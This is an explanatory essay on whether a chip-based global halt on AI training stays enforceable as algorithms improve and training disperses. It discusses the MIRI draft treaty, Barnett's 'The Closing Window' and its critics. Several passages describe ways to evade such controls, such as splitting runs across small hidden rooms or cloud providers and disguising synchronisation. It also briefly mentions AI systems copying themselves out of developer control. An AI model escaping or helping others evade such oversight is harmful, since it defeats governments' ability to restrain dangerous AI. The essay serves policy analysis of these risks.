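# How cheaper and more dispersed AI training weakens a halt enforced through chips

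## How control over chips could stop AI training

Under a halt on AI training, governments would agree to ban the training of AI models beyond a set limit and would enforce that ban. No such halt exists, but researchers have drafted proposals for one, and many rely on control over computer chips, an approach called compute governance. The most capable models are trained on enormous numbers of specialised chips, which governments can find and count far more easily than they can police ideas. However, researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with fewer chips, and other methods let chips in separate places train one model together. How much these developments make a chip-based halt harder to enforce depends on how the halt would operate.

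### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the amount of calculation used to make or run an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. In *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, the research group Epoch AI counts only the FLOP used to train the final version of a model, excluding failed runs and earlier experiments.

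A modern model consists of weights, up to trillions of adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights. A computer runs examples through the model, measures the error in the output, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this across a huge dataset. Pre-training builds a general model this way from scratch. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, trains an existing model further to give it particular skills or habits, usually with much less compute. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question.

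Plans for a halt concentrate on training because it takes far more chips than running a model. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. A model's weights are just a file, about a terabyte for the top openly available models. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner cannot prove to a rival government that every copy is gone, and those enforcing a halt would have to watch every small group of chips able to run it. Barnett concludes that governments would do far better to prevent the training.

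Running AI models for users, called inference, takes more of the world's chips than training does. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed for a training run, but millions of people use the models. Inspectors enforcing a halt would therefore mostly be looking at chips doing legitimate work, and would have to pick out the ones used for forbidden training.

### Why chips make a practical point of control

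*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for controlling AI through chips because outsiders can detect large collections of them, owners can stop others from using them, anyone can count them, and few companies make them.

The largest training sites are the easiest to detect because they use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips that cost about $30,000 each in 2025) draws more than 25 megawatts before storage and cooling. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who favour a halt, discuss hiding a cluster in a bunker in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that the diesel generators at the Cheyenne Mountain military complex in Colorado could probably power around 10,000 of the most advanced AI chips, but a long training run would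 burn roughly a tank truck of fuel every day. A site with 200,000 chips would need twenty trucks a day.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that some data centres may be underground or inside other industrial plants, where they would be harder to find. Finding a data centre also does not show inspectors what its chips are calculating.

Chips are also easier to withhold than the other ingredients of AI. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect it, and the capacity one person is using is unavailable to anyone else. Once an algorithm is published, anyone can copy it for free. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Chips also have known speeds, so a count of chips gives an estimate of how much they can compute.

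The supply chain for AI chips also depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs the vast majority of the chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed to make these processors. The main exception is China's own emerging supply chain.

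Ownership of AI chips is somewhat less concentrated than their manufacture. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Other owners held more than a quarter. Epoch AI put the total in operation at the end of 2025 at about 16 million H100-equivalents. Because chips differ in speed, this unit gives the number of H100s that would compute as fast.

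### From chips to FLOP

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give the formula that links hardware to training compute:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is measured in FLOP per second and time in seconds. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical utilisation for large training runs.

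An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation, it delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or roughly 1.25 × 10²² FLOP in a year.

At 40 per cent of peak performance, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need 80 H100s for a year, or about 290 for 100 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025.

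The formula does not include the chips' location. Distance matters only when slow connections keep chips waiting, which lowers utilisation.

### A draft treaty

The most detailed example of a halt is a draft agreement that Scher, Barnett and colleagues wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each could veto the decisions of its technical body. The draft sets four numerical limits, which Scher and colleagues describe as best guesses that need further study.

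| Limit | Level | Consequence above it | H100-years to reach it, at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | 80 |
| Post-training, including fine-tuning | 10²³ FLOP | Ban | 8 |
| Monitoring | 10²² FLOP | Advance report, approval and oversight | 0.8 |
| Cluster size | 16 H100-equivalents | Registration and a place in a monitored facility | n/a |

The ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is lower than the compute already used to train some models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ to train gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues set the threshold lower because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because better methods will let a 10²⁴ FLOP run produce a more capable model by the time any treaty takes effect.

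People could keep using existing models. Companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and a treaty could not recall the many whose weights are public. It could restrict further development of existing models, which is the purpose of the separate post-training limit. The draft treats any training of a pre-treaty model as post-training.

A developer could train a new model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. Before starting, the developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute, and it could use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to consent in writing. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during the run and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

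A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would give governments 120 days to locate every chip cluster above a set limit and move it into a declared facility. Governments would update a register of this hardware at least every 90 days, and inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to where they are installed. The draft would also limit research, because models could still improve through better algorithms if only the scale of training were capped. It would restrict work that sharply cuts the compute needed for highly capable general models, training methods that let developers work outside monitored facilities, and the development of better AI chips.

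Existing laws have higher compute thresholds than the draft treaty and require much less. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The gap is wider for clusters. A 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, required companies to report clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s, some 6,000 times the size at which the draft treaty's register would begin.

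### Why the treaty needs both a run threshold and a cluster threshold

A run threshold caps the total FLOP in one training run, and a cluster threshold caps how fast anyone can compute without being monitored, but neither does much without the other.

If a treaty had only the run threshold, a developer with 1,000 undeclared H100s could illegally reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, and inspectors would not know where to look. If it had only the cluster threshold, a company could register 100,000 chips, admit inspectors and legally train a model of any size.

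Together the limits make secret training slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They assume 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Under the more modest assumptions of the worked example above, reaching 10²⁴ would take five years. Either way, someone who stayed just within the cluster limit could secretly exceed the monitoring threshold fairly easily, but reaching the banned range would be impractical.

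The limit of 16 H100s is a compromise. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would exceed it by accident. A lower limit would cover more clusters, but small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily locate data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. They concede that enforcing their own limit of 16 would be challenging. A cluster of 16 is a millionth of the stock of chips that Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025.

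### Two conditions

Barnett observes that all of this works only if dangerous models require large, monitored clusters to train, and if any model that someone can train below the run threshold is harmless. He argues that both conditions are weakening.

Both conditions could fail at the same time. Suppose a new method let a developer train a dangerous model with 10²³ FLOP. That is a tenth of the banned level, so the developer could apply to train it lawfully, and the inspectors would have to recognise the danger during the run. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, somebody with 16 unregistered H100s could also train it undetected in about ten weeks.

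Suppose the model still needed 10²⁵ FLOP, but a developer could spread the work over forty hidden rooms with 16 H100s in each. If the chips lost no speed by being apart, they would finish in six months. The run would use ten times the legal limit. The run threshold would still be a sound rule, and the halt would fail only because it assumed that large runs need large clusters.

Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take with today's methods, so Scher and colleagues prefer to err on the low side. The second condition therefore rests on judgement. Models trained with around 10²² FLOP have so far seemed harmless to them, and they expect models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to be safe with 2025 algorithms.

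### Distributed and decentralized training

The forty hidden rooms are an extreme version of something developers already do. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two practices that people often conflate in policy debates. Both use methods that let chips exchange data less often.

In distributed training, one developer trains one model across several large data centres joined by fast links. Developers usually do this to get enough electricity. By mid-2025 the largest runs drew well over 100 megawatts, as much as about 80,000 households, and a company may find that much power more easily in several places than in one. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one data centre, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. A halt can cover this kind of training with little change, because each site is still large and one company is responsible for all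 of them.

Decentralized training links many small sites, often with different owners, over ordinary internet connections. The start-up Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-1 this way, using chips on different continents that synchronized their work once every 38 minutes. Such projects aim to let volunteers and small firms build models that rival those of the big companies. Kryś and colleagues note that none had yet become fully decentralized, meaning that it ran with no coordinator. If one did, a government would have nobody to order to stop it.

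The size of the sites matters more to an inspector than who owns them. A state that split one secret run among hundreds of small rooms would be just as hard to catch as a network of volunteers, even though it gave all the orders itself. Scher and colleagues tried to close this route in their draft by counting chips as a single cluster if they share a building, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on the same task, wherever they are. They also set a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s, to make it harder to train a large model on many small clusters. A run split among small rooms would therefore break the cluster rule as well as the run threshold from the first day, but inspectors would still have to find the rooms.

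## The argument that the chance to impose a halt is shrinking

Barnett wrote *The Closing Window* for governments that have not decided whether they want a halt. He argues that they could lose the ability to impose one before they decide, and that a handful of measures now would preserve that ability. He wants major governments to be able to impose sufficient restrictions if they come to believe that further work on the most advanced AI poses unacceptable risks. Barnett presented the paper at a workshop on technical AI governance at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference.

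Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Summary* (2026) of its governance research calls a global halt the only sufficient response to the approach of smarter-than-human AI. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone will accept a weaker case for building the means to stop it. But the argument requires only the milder assumption that governments might some day want to restrain AI.

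### An off switch before a halt

The idea of preparing early comes from an earlier research agenda. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) described four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI. The United States could race to build superintelligence and use it to control AI development everywhere. Governments could continue to leave the companies mostly alone. Rival powers could hold each other back by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Or countries could jointly build the ability to stop dangerous AI work, and later use it. Barnett and Scher prefer this last scenario, which they call Off Switch and Halt. They judge the risk of losing control of AI to be high under an American race or a light-touch approach, medium under threats of sabotage and low under a halt. They concede that a halt would be difficult to implement and would delay the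 benefits of AI, and they give it a medium risk of locking in bad values or an authoritarian order.

The off switch is the technical, legal and institutional machinery that a legitimate authority, such as the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, would need to stop dangerous AI work worldwide for a long time. Building it would not commit anyone to using it, and it could have several levels, from a short pause to a ban lasting decades. Barnett and Scher ask whether a first version could cover the United States alone. Scher and colleagues guess that an American pause would last only around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

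If governments used the switch, Barnett and Scher expect up to three stages. Governments would first deal with any immediate danger, such as an AI system that had copied itself out of its developer's control. They would then pause development for months or years, largely by controlling chips, while they worked on something more durable. A long moratorium would follow, lasting until researchers had justified confidence that AI development could resume without catastrophe. Some AI work, such as narrow systems for biology and medicine, would continue throughout.

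Barnett and Scher separate the switch from the halt because they see too little political will for a halt. They hope that people who do not fear extinction will still want the switch, since governments could also use it against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. Malo Bourgon of MIRI made a similar case to a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he acknowledged that the political will was missing but argued for building the capability anyway, so that the option would exist.

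Some people who do not call for a halt also want to prepare early. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should prepare to regulate AI rather than decide now whether to regulate it. They object to strict precaution partly because it gives governments little guidance on what to regulate while the risks remain uncertain. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety*, is closer to MIRI's view. Its author thinks people should try hard to get into a position to restrain AI, but worries that restraint could concentrate power, give ground to authoritarian regimes, or create an overhang, in which chips and methods pile up during a halt and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends.

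In 2025, Barnett and Scher warned that chips might not remain a useful point of control, because better algorithms could cut the compute that dangerous AI needs, developers could use untracked or scattered chips, and countries could learn to make their own chips. They guessed that building an off switch would take months or more, and MIRI has since written that it could take years. A government that started building one only after an emergency might not have it ready in time.

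### The premises

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett turns that warning into an argument for starting now. It rests on five premises:

1. A halt must prevent the training of dangerous models, because governments could not reliably contain one that already existed.
2. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs, first below the run threshold and later to an amount that small unmonitored clusters can supply.
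3. Distributed and decentralized methods let a developer spread a run over clusters that are each too small to register, even if the whole run still takes a great deal of compute.
4. Governments would find most of these changes difficult or impossible to reverse.
5. Nobody can recognise beforehand the point at which a halt stops being feasible.

He concludes that governments should build the means of monitoring before they decide whether to halt.

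The premises about algorithms and scattered training are empirical, since researchers can measure how much compute a given level of ability takes from year to year and how well models train over slow connections. The premise about containment is partly empirical, since it assumes that models will stay cheap to run and that nobody will find a way to prove that a model has been deleted. The last two premises are forecasts and judgements. A government would also want to know how much harder each year of delay makes a halt, which is another empirical question.

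### Why a halt has to act on training

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm itself, if it could substantially help to build a model that could, or if somebody could modify it to do either. A model that automated AI research would count even if it could not hurt anyone directly. Barnett worries about such models in particular because they could improve algorithms rapidly just by running, which takes few chips.

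Deleting a dangerous model would not reassure a rival government, because ordinary training produces many copies. Developers run the model on many chips at once and save its weights repeatedly. Tamper-proof logs might not reassure the rival either, because an attacker may be able to recover weights from secure hardware through side channels, which are physical traces such as power use. The developer itself might try to take a copy, and would find it much easier than an outsider would.

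Barnett would therefore want governments to start monitoring the developer's chips as soon as they learned of such a model, but a copy might already be elsewhere by then. If the weights became public, he thinks the model would very probably run on a cluster too small to register. Inspectors would then have to check that even small clusters ran only approved models or did no forbidden work.

He acknowledges that the sharp difference between training and inference comes from present methods and may blur. Reasoning models already improve their answers by computing longer. If a model could become dangerous just by running long enough, a halt would have to cover inference too. That might be manageable if the model needed so much compute to become dangerous this way that only large, monitored clusters could supply it.

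### How the thresholds fail

Algorithmic progress weakens the run threshold before it weakens the cluster threshold. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, ten times the draft treaty's limit, a tenfold gain in efficiency would bring it down to the limit. Any further gain would let a developer apply to train it lawfully. Governments could lower the limit, but they would then also ban or supervise more work that is harmless.

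At that stage the cluster threshold still helps, because on Scher and colleagues' assumptions a cluster just under the threshold would need two years for the run. After a further hundredfold gain, it would need about a week. Lowering the run threshold again would achieve little, since inspectors would not know where the cluster was. In Barnett's extreme case, someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip. He thinks control through compute would probably be infeasible by then.

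Scattered training weakens the cluster threshold without using less compute. Kryś and colleagues stress that the new methods change how developers can use chips but do not reduce the number they need. They expect the largest companies to keep their lead and controls on chip exports to stay relevant. They worry that a developer could split one run among several cloud providers, each of which would see only a modest job. Ansari compares this to money launderers splitting payments to stay below a bank's reporting limit.

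Providers might notice the pattern by comparing how much data their customers exchange and which addresses they send it to, but they would have to share that information with each other. A developer could also disguise the pattern by varying how often the sites synchronise. Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely anyone is to try.

Barnett lists four possible ways for governments to respond to scattered training. They could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, or lower the size at which clusters must register, which would make tracking harder and more intrusive. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, although a competent adversary might evade them, or leave the search to intelligence agencies. He claims that a halt would need extra monitoring or restrictions to cope with scattered training, not that such training would defeat all four responses.

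Ansari, who is outside MIRI, has a similar worry. He writes that the assumption that inspectors can see large training clusters is increasingly fragile and could erode within a decade if distributed training keeps growing.

Chips are also spreading. Barnett points to smuggling and to legitimate sales that are quickly increasing the number of chips in smaller countries. Most AI chips are still in American data centres, but he is less concerned with that share than with the absolute number of unmonitored chips, because a halt fails once somebody has enough hidden chips for one dangerous run. States that expect a halt might stockpile chips beforehand.

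Scher and colleagues also expect that the longer governments delay an agreement, the more likely hardware is to spread and the supply chain to loosen. They think their proposed treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could weaken it. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that stopping superintelligence "gets harder every month", and that plans to stop it later would restrict personal freedom more and be more likely to fail.

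### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett collects these developments in a table of fifteen pathways by which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He groups them under failures of hardware control, erosion of the thresholds, creation of dangerous models, and loss of political feasibility. He also rates how far governments could reverse each pathway.

| Rating | Pathways |
|---|---|
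| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new AI paradigms and gains from longer inference; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of AI that can operate and spread without human help |
| Difficult to reverse | Distributed training; loss of track of existing chips; loss of track of new chip production; failure of restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes |
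| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of international verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

The table also has a grid that marks where one pathway can directly cause another and where it makes another's effects worse. Algorithmic progress and distributed training each make the other's effects worse. The forty hidden rooms described earlier could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in six months if the distance between them didn't slow training. If a new algorithm made training ten times as efficient, four rooms could do the equivalent training in the same time. If the rooms couldn't be linked, a single room using that algorithm would need two years.

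Barnett marks both developments as possible direct causes of a catastrophically dangerous model, along with six other pathways that include losing track of chips and states refusing verification. Governments could lose the option to impose a halt through a change that they might in principle have reversed, if somebody trained a dangerous model first.

Most of the reversible pathways are political decisions. A state that refuses inspectors this year can admit them next year. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. Tampering with chip monitors is a technical problem, but governments have a crude remedy: they could disconnect their chips or cut the power and let a rival's inspectors check, although they could not then run existing AI models on those chips.

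Nobody can withdraw a training method after thousands of people have read about it, which probably explains the rating for algorithmic progress. Distributed training also consists largely of published methods, but its milder rating makes sense if the memory caps and smaller cluster limits would work, because governments could then counter the methods without having to withdraw them.

The ratings are coarse. Barnett rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but he also writes that very wide proliferation might be effectively irreversible. Governments with enough political support could recover chips from a few hidden facilities far more easily than from thousands of small owners. He gives no dates or probabilities for any of the pathways, so a government cannot use the table to judge which loss to expect first.

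### Acting without a warning

Barnett gives three reasons why governments cannot wait for a clear sign of danger. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, nobody can say what a model will be able to do before training it, and researchers have no reliable way to test whether a model could drive dangerous AI development by itself. Governments might discover only afterwards that they had passed a dangerous point, so he recommends acting early.

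Uncertainty alone does not show that the line is close. The line could be decades away, in which case a government would lose little by waiting, or the world could already have passed it, in which case monitoring would come too late. Early action makes sense if there is a fair chance that the line lies between those extremes and if preparing is a small burden compared with losing the option. Much of Barnett's case therefore depends on how great a burden his proposals to governments would impose.

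He wants governments to find existing stocks of AI chips, at home and abroad, and to enforce export controls against smugglers. He also wants new chips to carry a tamper-resistant mechanism that reports their location and cannot be switched off. Governments could also limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent cloud computing, so that the chips stay in a few large data centres.

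He would restrict exports of chipmaking machines to keep chip production concentrated. At a minimum, governments should let these machines spread only to countries likely to accept a future verification system. MIRI considers control over chips very promising because the supply chain is brittle, and expects such control to become much less promising if the chain expands before governments act.

Barnett asks governments to fund research into monitoring mechanisms, or to require chip makers to develop them. These mechanisms would have to distinguish training from inference and withstand attacks by states. Existing work has not gone beyond prototypes and demonstrations. On-site inspectors and tamper-proof cameras could supplement the mechanisms.

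Governments would also need to know when to act. Barnett proposes that AI developers report their models' capabilities, any incidents and their hardware stocks, with legal protection for whistleblowers. Governments might go further and station resident inspectors at the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. He admits that existing benchmarks often miss important abilities, which makes it hard to turn test results into a clear limit.

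Last, he asks for diplomacy, above all between the United States and China. The two governments could begin by exchanging the locations of their major data centres and information about their most capable internal models. This would build some of the trust that inspections require and help each side judge how close the other was to a dangerous model.

Barnett describes the costs of this programme as relatively small, but he gives no estimate. Exchanging information and funding research would cost little compared with what companies spend on data centres. Limits on chip sales would cost more, because they would take business from manufacturers and leave small buyers dependent on cloud companies. Export controls on chip-making machines would also hold back countries that want their own chip industry. In Barnett's favour, the programme could be useful even without a halt, since governments would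 need largely the same monitoring to slow or steer AI development. It would be less useful to a government content to rely on liability law and companies' own safety reports.

None of the five measures would slow algorithmic progress or distributed training. In 2025, Barnett and Scher asked how governments might discourage research on both through rules, funding and social norms, but Barnett's later paper leaves restrictions on research until the halt itself. Tracking chips would reduce the hardware available for secretly using the new methods. But the compute needed to train a dangerous model would keep falling in the meantime, so a halt could tolerate fewer and fewer untracked chips.

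## The opposing cases: chip control lasts, or was the wrong tool

Two groups of writers would disagree with Barnett's conclusion. The first expects the most dangerous training runs to stay large and visible, which would give governments more time than he predicts. The second thinks compute is a poor basis for rules however early governments start, and a few in this group want training to escape central control. Most of these writers had regulation in mind, such as reporting duties for developers of large models. A halt would rely much more heavily on chip control, so some of their arguments apply to it better than others.

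### Who gains from cheaper training

Cheaper training lets small developers do what only large ones could do before, but the large ones gain as well. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) analyzes the consequences.

They start from the money a developer spends. An investment *i* buys a compute budget *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), which depends on the price of hardware. That budget produces a model with performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), which depends on the quality of the algorithms. Putting the two together gives

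*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so the same investment buys more performance each year. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better algorithms lower the FLOP that a model needs, while cheaper hardware only makes the chips easier to acquire.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. The access effect is that, over time, it takes less money to reach a given level of performance, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that the same amount of money buys better performance, so everyone's best model improves, including the leader's.

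Suppose nobody can yet afford to train a model with some dangerous ability. After one round of improvements, only the company with the largest budget can. After a second round, a mid-sized firm can, and after a third, an individual can. By then the first company has moved on to a more capable model. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will usually discover new dangers first, and that overseeing them can deal with the most severe risks for a time.

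The example assumes that everyone's budget stays constant and that everyone learns of each improvement at once. In practice, the leaders have pulled further ahead in both spending and knowledge. AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and the leading developers publish less and less about their methods. The example also assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. If a leading company publishes its weights, or someone steals them, everybody else can use the model without waiting until they can train their own.

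The leaders' advantage also shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, so later improvements were worth little and smaller developers caught up. Some dangerous abilities might behave the same way. If a model could already give a terrorist everything he needed to make a pathogen, a rival's better model would not make the first one safer. Some dangerous abilities also don't need large training runs. The protein-structure model AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of what OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took, and Pilz and colleagues think similar biological tools could help somebody develop a weapon.

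### Few owners and visible sites

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* applies similar reasoning to dispersed training. "Decentralized training" in the title mostly means what Kryś and colleagues call "distributed training".

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that training a leading model across a network of ordinary computers would be almost impossible. Chips normally exchange updates several times a second, and every connection between them adds a delay, as does the speed of light over long distances. Companies can link several data centres, but they lose some efficiency, and nobody outside them knows how much. Companies still try to build giant sites, even though it is hard to find enough electricity for them.

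Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two of the three researchers behind the access and performance effects, told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own data centres with enough compute to train a leading model, even across several locations. A government could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips ended up. Cloud companies could also pool the usage data they already collect to catch training runs split across sites. Heim and Pilz think the sites would still be too big to hide, and that making them small enough would require laying a great deal of fibre-optic cable between them. Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis said Microsoft alone had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion.

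The article and the 2023 paper have two experts in common, so their agreement adds little independent support. The bigger problem is that Heim and Pilz were talking about leading models, which need more compute every year. A halt would have to stop anyone from training a model above a fixed level of danger, and the compute needed to reach a fixed level falls over time. About 290 H100s could reach the draft treaty's training limit in 100 days. They would cost less than $9 million at 2025 prices, which far more than a dozen companies could afford. If algorithms had improved enough to make a model of that size dangerous, inspectors might see every leading run and still miss a dangerous smaller one.

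Transformer's article also warns about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which separate machines can do without constantly exchanging data. Companies might therefore spread this kind of training more widely, without the large sites and new cables that make runs visible. Erdil cautioned that researchers understand reinforcement learning less well than pre-training.

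The warning matters more for a halt than for regulation of leading companies. Reinforcement learning is usually part of post-training, and thousands of people already have copies of capable models that they could train further. One unregistered room of 16 H100s could exceed the draft treaty's post-training limit within months, and several rooms working together could do so faster if they needed to exchange little data.

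### What a lead is worth

Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious people the critical period. Its length depends on the gap between the leader and everyone else. If the leader uses *R* times as much compute as a smaller developer, and the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of *g* each year, the smaller developer can match the leader's present model after

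years = log *R* / log *g*

as long as its own compute stays the same. With a hundredfold gap, it would take about four years if compute needs fell threefold each year, and just over one year if they fell sixtyfold. Those are the two ends of the range that Barnett cites.

Governments can use the critical period only if they know it has begun. Pilz and colleagues want leading developers to test their models thoroughly and share what they find. Governments could then prepare, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and the leading developers could use their stronger models to find and fix security flaws before attackers exploited them with weaker models. This would work badly where attack is easier than defence. For example, even an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a poorer one.

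Barnett would reply that it is already too late once the first dangerous model exists, if that model can help to build worse ones or if its owner can hide a copy. A lead gives society time to strengthen its defences against misuse, but it offers much less protection against a model that its own developer cannot control. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that if such a model appeared and the leaders refused to use it, cheaper training would still increase the risk that somebody else eventually built one.

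Pilz and colleagues also weaken their own side's case on pauses. They expect a pause agreed among developers to work only while few people can train dangerous models, and in a long pause the access effect would keep increasing that number. Stopping these people might take global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and even then full control "may remain an elusive goal".

A halt would also change who benefits from better algorithms. Companies that obeyed it could not use the new methods at full scale, while someone with a secret cluster could, so the leaders' margin would shrink. The first case is therefore reassuring about monitoring the industry as it is now, but less so about a halt that lasts for decades, unless research slows down too.

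### Compute as a measure of danger

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker criticizes the choice of compute itself as a basis for regulating AI. She examined the thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU AI Act and 10²⁶ FLOP in the 2023 US executive order, and found no justification in either document for choosing that number over a higher or lower one. At the time, Hooker headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, which drew on her essay in *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer for policymakers.

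Hooker argues that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Better data, fine-tuning, and training a small model on a larger one's outputs all improve a model while adding little to its own FLOP count. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among models with up to 13 billion weights rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Aya 23 8B, from Cohere's research arm, has 4.5 per cent as many weights as the older BLOOM and easily outperformed it. These comparisons count weights rather than FLOP, and a small model can use a lot of compute if its developer trains it on enough data. They still show that size is a poor guide to ability when the models come from different years.

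She also doubts that anyone can tell where a threshold should go. Formulas known as scaling laws predict how accurately a model will guess the next piece of text as compute grows, but policymakers need to know when a model will be able to do something dangerous. Many abilities have grown erratically with scale, though some, such as skill at writing code, have improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute. Studies of scaling also often rely on fewer than 100 models.

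A badly specified limit is also easy to evade. The US order set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological data. One protein model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold without any clear increase in danger. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological data just under half of the total. FLOP counts usually leave out what happens after training, such as letting a model reason longer or search the web.

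Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts itself. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, including compute, and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent. This suits a regulator with a limited number of auditors, but it would not work for a halt, because there would always be a top 10 per cent, whether that year's models were all harmless or all dangerous. An index that includes performance also requires a finished model to test, and Barnett wants to stop the model from being finished.

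Defenders of thresholds reply that compute is useful as a first filter. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call thresholds one tool among many and say capability tests should supplement them, not replace them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues more narrowly that the most capable language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new risks will probably appear in them first. A first filter can be quite inaccurate and still be useful, because a regulator who flags a harmless model loses only the effort of checking it.

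Under a halt, by contrast, the threshold decides what people may build. A limit set too high lets a dangerous model through, and one set too low bans useful work. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) defends thresholds as a simple but imprecise way to select models for closer scrutiny, which is a weaker claim than a halt needs. Scher and colleagues would deliberately set the limit low. Whether that is sensible depends on how bad the worst outcome would be, which Hooker's essay does not settle. Given her evidence of uncertainty, a regulator worried about paperwork would set a high limit, while a government worried about extinction would set a low one.

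### Rules that training can slip past

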